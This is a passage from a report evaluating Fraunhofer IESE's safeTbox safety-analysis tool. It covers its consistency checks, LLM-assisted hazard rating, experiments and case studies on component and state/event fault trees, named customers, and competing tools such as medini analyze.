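This check finds requirements that address no modelled failure, but it misses modelled failures that no requirement addresses, which is arguably the more dangerous gap. Finding those would need the reverse check, that for every $f$ there is an $r$, and the other two checks don't do this either. If the indicators' fault tree contained "lamp current measured on the wrong side" and nobody had written a requirement about it, the model could still pass all three checks.

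I-SafE also checked for incompatible integrity levels, for example an ASIL C requirement on a component that its supplier developed only to ASIL A. Some differences are legitimate, because ISO 26262 allows designers to split an ASIL C requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, one at ASIL B and one at ASIL A. Antonino and colleagues do not explain how the program handled these cases.

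It is unclear which of these checks are still in safeTbox. The only consistency checks listed on the Fraunhofer IESE product page concern the interfaces of elements, like the port synchronisation for component fault trees. The page may be incomplete. It may also be incomplete for FMEA, since a Fraunhofer IESE slide on combined safety and security work lists safeTbox as the supporting tool for FMEA. Anyone with a trial copy could test the integrity check in a few minutes by assigning an ASIL C requirement to an ASIL A component.

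Even a full set of checks would only compare parts of the model with each other. If nobody thought of the trailer, the model has no trailer hazard, requirement or fault tree, so the checks would find no missing link. They would also miss the problem when a goal has a valid link to a test report that doesn't support the goal.

### Language models for the hazard list

The completeness of the hazard list thus depends on the people who write it. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) describes an analysis in which the participants, some with more than ten years' experience, needed several rounds to reach a consistent result, even though the vehicle had few functions. According to the paper, an analysis based on expert knowledge alone may miss scenarios.

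Fraunhofer IESE has since built a tool called LASAR that uses a large language model for this work. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, the language model sorts a catalogue of situations into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the engineer checks the sorting. For each hazard and situation, the language model then proposes ratings for severity, exposure and controllability, with reasons and real-world examples. The engineer accepts or changes the ratings, and LASAR enters the result in a HARA table.

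Hillen, Helten and Reich (2024) explain in *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment* that this arrangement is needed because language model output was not reliable enough for safety documents without human review and approval. They report that engineers in a case study benefited from the proposed ratings and the reasons given for them. Fraunhofer IESE adds that engineers felt more confident in the quality of the analysis. Neither gives figures for time saved, situations found or errors made. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI powered safety and security analysis* also promises greater completeness and efficiency but provides no measurements.

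None of these descriptions mentions safeTbox, and there is no public evidence that the two programs are connected, although Jan Reich worked on both. LASAR's table is meant to fit into a company's existing templates, so a team could presumably copy the results into safeTbox.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* expresses doubt that language models can reason about matters like severity in the way LASAR requires. Wu and colleagues' results support that doubt, at least for the nine models they tested, including GPT-5.5. All their cases concern unintended drive force, such as a car that accelerates by itself. The models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for connecting the hazardous event to its cause and situation. The best score for the ASIL was 0.261, on a measure that gives rare levels the same weight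 as common ones, and the best score for controllability was 0.216.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the ratings more dangerous. The share of ASIL A to C cases that they wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Wu and colleagues did not test LASAR, and an engineer who reviews each proposal may catch such errors. But LASAR provides the model's reasons to help that engineer, and a plausible reason for a rating that is too low could also mislead. Engineers could reduce this risk by rating controllability themselves before looking at the model's proposal.

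## What experiments, case studies and industrial use show

A component fault tree (CFT) gives the same result as an ordinary fault tree if engineers draw both correctly. The case for CFTs therefore depends on whether people who use them make fewer mistakes, finish sooner or find the diagrams easier to change. Researchers have tested this in a few small experiments, apparently without using safeTbox.

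### Experiments on component fault trees

In *Experimental comparison of two safety analysis methods and its replication* (2013), Jung, Höfig and colleagues had seven doctoral researchers model failures with both CFTs and ordinary fault trees, then repeated the experiment with eleven experts from industry. Everyone used both methods, so differences in skill between participants could not favour either method. The numbers of correct and incorrect solutions did not differ significantly, but the participants rated CFTs higher for consistency, clarity and maintainability.

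*A controlled experiment on component fault trees* (Jung, Jedlitschka and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 18 people from industry and academia used both methods on avionics tasks. The two papers almost certainly report the same work, because the same five people wrote both, the participant counts of seven and eleven add up to 18, and the abstracts give the findings in nearly the same words. Counting the papers separately would give 36 participants instead of 18.

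With only 18 participants, the lack of a significant difference in correctness is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. A paired comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. CFTs could have prevented or caused a modest share of mistakes without the experiment showing it.

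The ratings favour CFTs more clearly, but they are opinions. A direct test of maintainability would ask people to update a finished model after a design change, such as the addition of a second crash sensor, and record how long they took and what they forgot. Engineers who like a notation may be more willing to keep their models up to date, which would be a benefit, but nobody has measured it here.

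The researchers also had ties to the method. Two of the five, Dominik Domis and Kai Höfig, had helped to build CFTs into UML, and Fraunhofer IESE lists both papers among its publications. The keywords include Cassidian, an aerospace and defence company, which probably supplied the industry experts. The abstracts don't name any software. The institute only began working on Enterprise Architect in 2013, so the participants are unlikely to have used even an early version of safeTbox. They did use the same kind of CFT as safeTbox, which is attached to a design model.

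A 2018 experiment was less favourable to CFTs. Researchers from Magdeburg and Siemens asked 13 computer science students to analyse a case study, each using either CFTs or ordinary fault trees. They wanted to know whether CFTs help people with little safety experience, and whether such people can understand each other's models. They had the impression that CFTs were easier to use and understand, but the results did not support this.

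The students who worked component by component also seemed to overlook failures that did not fit into a component, such as common causes, external events and problems spanning several components. This is plausible, because a flood that disables two crash sensors doesn't belong to either sensor or arrive through a port. Yet a shared cause of this kind dominated the result in the airbag example.

The result comes from only 13 beginners, so it serves as a warning but can't show how often engineers make this mistake. It still deserves some weight because the researchers had no obvious reason to look for it. Two of the four worked at Siemens, which has promoted CFTs, and one had taken part in the 2013 experiment. safeTbox can calculate the effect of a common cause only after somebody has thought of it, so teams that use CFTs should probably search for common causes in a separate step.

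### Experiments on state/event fault trees

Two experiments at Kaiserslautern tested state/event fault trees, which represent the order and timing of failures. ESSaRel supported these trees but safeTbox apparently does not, so the results are more relevant to the history of the tools than to a buyer today.

Mouaffo, Jamboti and Taibi, in *Empirical Evaluation of State Event Fault Tree and Dynamic Fault Tree*, compared them with dynamic fault trees, which add gates for spare parts and for the order of events to an ordinary fault tree. Eight students and six researchers modelled a system that helps elderly people live at home. The experimenters divided them at random into two groups of seven, and each group used one method for three increasingly difficult tasks. The averages were:

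| Task | Time, dynamic | Time, state/event | Model quality, dynamic | Model quality, state/event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 min | 12.9 min | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 9.1 min | 21.1 min | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 18.0 min | 27.4 min | 3.2 | 3.9 |

Over all three tasks, the state/event fault tree group took about 61 minutes and the dynamic fault tree group 35. Only the time difference in the second task was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Chance could easily explain the differences in model quality (p-values from 0.32 to 0.69), although Mouaffo and colleagues conclude that people produce better models with state/event fault trees. The comparison of times wasn't quite fair, because dynamic fault trees look much like the ordinary ones the students knew from lectures, and the group that used them understood its method better after the training.

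For the other experiment, described in *Empirical Evaluation of State Event Fault Tree and Fault Tree combined with Markov Chains*, the same researchers had students use both methods. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) gives the number of students as 27, but the published standard errors imply that only 11 supplied usable times. On average, these students needed 22.4 minutes with state/event fault trees and 16.3 with fault trees and Markov chains (p = 0.069). The order in which they used the methods made a large difference:

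| Group | State/event fault trees | Fault trees with Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| State/event first (6 students) | 28.7 min | 16.2 min |
| Markov chains first (5 students) | 14.8 min | 16.4 min |

Students who already knew the system from the other task were slightly faster with state/event fault trees. The extra time may therefore have gone into learning the system and an unfamiliar notation, and might shrink with practice. Five or six people per group are too few to be sure.

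In the study by Mouaffo and colleagues, state/event fault trees had an average score for ease of 0.71, against 0.74 for Markov chains, and the difference was not significant. When asked to compare the two methods directly, the students leaned slightly towards Markov chains. Mouaffo and colleagues conclude that state/event fault trees were easier and more effective, but their figures do not support this.

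They also asked for tool support, so they seem to have worked without ESSaRel. That probably put the method at a disadvantage, because state/event fault trees have many kinds of elements and rules about which ones may connect, and a program could catch invalid connections as people draw them.

### Case studies

The main published case study of safeTbox itself comes from its developers. In 2020, they reported using realization views, which are separate diagrams for each hazard, on several vehicle subsystems, including the external lights, brakes, battery management and power train. They simplified or disguised the published models to protect intellectual property, and described only the direction lights in detail.

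They modelled two of the three hazards. For lamps that flash on the wrong side, they left the lamps out of the diagram because a short circuit could switch a lamp on but is very unlikely to make it flash in the usual rhythm. For lamps that fail to flash, they included the lamps because a blown lamp is an obvious cause. The two diagrams shared many functions but only a few failure modes, such as "direction lamp wrongly detected as active".

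The developers then merged both hazards into one diagram for comparison. Even with two hazards, they found it difficult to tell which functions and failure modes belonged to which hazard, although they had taken care to keep the lines from crossing. Their other example was the crowded model with five hazards. A non-disclosure agreement prevented them from explaining it, so they printed an overview with coloured borders around a few parts.

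The direction lights example makes a good case that separate diagrams are easier to read, and readers can compare the two versions themselves. It doesn't show that engineers save time or make fewer errors, because the developers drew both versions and didn't measure either outcome. The developers also acknowledge that separate views mean more diagrams to maintain. A better test would be to give two groups of reviewers the same model with the same deliberate mistakes, merged for one group and divided by hazard for the other. Counting the mistakes each group found would show whether the clearer diagrams lead to better reviews.

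Höfig and colleagues, at Siemens and Bosch, compared CFTs with classic fault trees on two real systems, whose names they changed. They did not name the software they used, so their work is evidence about the method and not about safeTbox. In the first system, a display combines sensor data with GPS data. The classic trees for losing all position data and for losing part of it were identical except for one gate, so an analyst had to do nearly the same work twice and would have to revise both trees after a change. In the CFT, partial loss appeared only in the component that processes the data, so somebody who changed another component could ignore partial loss.

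The second system has two channels, each with two control units and two actuators. A cross link lets the control units of one channel steer the actuators of the other, so the system still works if one channel loses its control units and the other its actuators. The engineers needed a while to be sure their classic fault tree for this arrangement was right. With CFTs, almost all the difficult logic ended up in one component, the switch, and they felt more confident in the result.

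Höfig and colleagues also expect CFTs to help large teams find design errors. If the team responsible for the display's processing asks what could cause a wrong input signal, the team that supplies the signal has to investigate, even if it had never considered that failure. When a design changes, the component's tree is the natural place to record the change, whereas in a classic tree a hurried analyst can attach another cause to the topmost OR gate.

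The Siemens and Bosch engineers' experience seems to conflict with that of safeTbox's developers. The engineers valued a single model that covers several top events, while the developers divided theirs by hazard and reused little. Both can be right, because some top events share more causes than others. The two losses in the display have almost the same causes, but indicators that flash on the wrong side and indicators that stay dark have mostly different ones. safeTbox allows several top events in one view, so its users can decide case by case whether to combine them.

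Höfig and colleagues didn't measure time or errors, and they write that it is hard to prove one modelling technique better than another. The comparison is more independent than the developers' case study because Siemens and Bosch don't sell safeTbox. But it is not fully independent, because Höfig had worked on CFTs at Kaiserslautern and DEIS, an EU research project in which Fraunhofer IESE was a partner, funded the work.

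### Customers and research projects

Hitachi appears to be the only company that Fraunhofer IESE publicly names in connection with safeTbox. ISO 26262 was written for conventional cars, and Hitachi wanted to know what safety engineering for automated cars would require. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety Engineering for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels*, the two organizations examined existing and planned standards and developed an initial method, supported by safeTbox. They presented the results at the SafeComp conference in Sweden in 2018.

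Shiro Yamaoka, a department manager at Hitachi, credits the cooperation with "substantial success for Hitachi R&D". His team designed the functional architecture of autonomous driving systems and analysed its safety at the same time, which safeTbox is meant to make possible. But this is a customer's statement in a promotional leaflet, and it gives no figures. It concerns research, so it does not show that Hitachi used safeTbox for a vehicle on sale.

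The institute has worked on at least one such vehicle, an electric car called the e.GO Life. Its maker, e.GO Mobile in Aachen, hired the institute to do the safety engineering that ISO 26262 requires. Fraunhofer IESE's *Functional safety for an all-electric passenger car* doesn't mention safeTbox, but the institute's engineers may well have used it, since Fraunhofer IESE's *Automotive & Mobility* describes it as the tool with which they combine safety and security analyses in one model. It is also unclear whether they used safeTbox in their work for Bosch, where they helped to develop a safety concept for a cloud service for automated driving.

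Research projects are another route into industry. Fraunhofer IESE lists only one for safeTbox, CrESt, which developed a methodology for highly automated systems that work together. The institute does not explain in the listing what safeTbox contributed.

Other projects took up the method. Schlick, Gruber and colleagues (2014), in *Specification, Development and Assessment for Safety Engineering*, list CFTs among the building blocks of CRYSTAL, a European project whose participants included Alstom, Infineon and EADS. One co-author, Santiago Velasco, later helped lead safeTbox's development. In DEIS, Fraunhofer IESE worked with Siemens, General Motors, the engineering company AVL and others on "digital dependability identities". Armengaud, Macher and colleagues (2017), in *DEIS*, describe these as safety cases that accompany a component throughout its life, so that a carmaker could combine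 its suppliers' safety cases into one for the whole car. They mention CFTs as one technique for the analysis these safety cases contain. Such projects introduce companies to CFTs, but a partner that adopts them can draw them in a program other than safeTbox.

More practitioners probably encounter safeTbox through consulting than through licence sales, though there are no public figures for either. A manufacturer can hire Fraunhofer IESE for an analysis, which the institute's engineers can do in safeTbox. The institute also offers to help companies introduce the methods and fit them to their existing tools. In 2017, the safeTbox team offered to adapt the program to a company's processes, which could mean giving a hazard table the columns that the company's assessors expect.

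Fraunhofer IESE says that its developers extended safeTbox's features step by step through many projects, so the tool partly reflects what clients and research partners needed. This may be why it covers so many steps of the safety process. A feature may also have started as the answer to one project's problem, and a new customer may need the institute's help to get the full benefit from it.

Fraunhofer IESE reports more than 2,000 customer projects, but that number covers all its work, from software architecture to business models. The institute says automated analyses in safeTbox save time and money, but it gives no measurements. Sparx Systems, which promotes safeTbox as an addition to its own program, also promises greater efficiency but names no customers. Companies often keep safety work confidential, so safeTbox may have more users than the few named publicly. A prospective buyer could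 ask the institute for a reference customer that has used safeTbox to get a product certified.

### Competing tools

Such a buyer also has alternatives. In 2020, safeTbox's developers named medini analyze from Ansys, SOX from Enco and PREEvision from Vector as programs that cover most of the safety process. They wrote that no other commercial tool properly supported CFTs, but they had an interest in that conclusion, and Ansys now documents a CFT function for medini analyze, which weakens it.

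In medini analyze, users attach fault trees to parts of the design model and reuse them much as in safeTbox. A part can have several trees for different situations or product variants, which serves a similar purpose to realization views. The tool can also convert a component fault tree (CFT) into a classic fault tree for authorities that do not recognise CFTs.

medini analyze and safeTbox differ in two practical ways. First, the editor in medini analyze does not yet let users draw lines from one event to several others, as with the power supply that feeds two processors. Users need transfer gates instead, which are cross-references between places in the diagram. The logic is the same, but the shared cause is harder to see. Second, when somebody adds an output failure to a component, medini analyze users have to start an update before the failure appears in existing instances, whereas safeTbox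 updates the instances' ports automatically.

Ansys describes the probability calculations in this beta function as fully supported, but the incomplete qualification of its cut sets is a serious limitation for a safety case. A missing cut set could hide a fault that could cause an accident on its own. The developers could still argue that medini analyze lacks proper support, though the gap is narrower than they suggest. Fraunhofer IESE doesn't mention a qualification for safeTbox's calculations on its product page. Engineers who want to use cut sets from either program as evidence should ask the vendor how it has tested them, and could check a few small models by hand.
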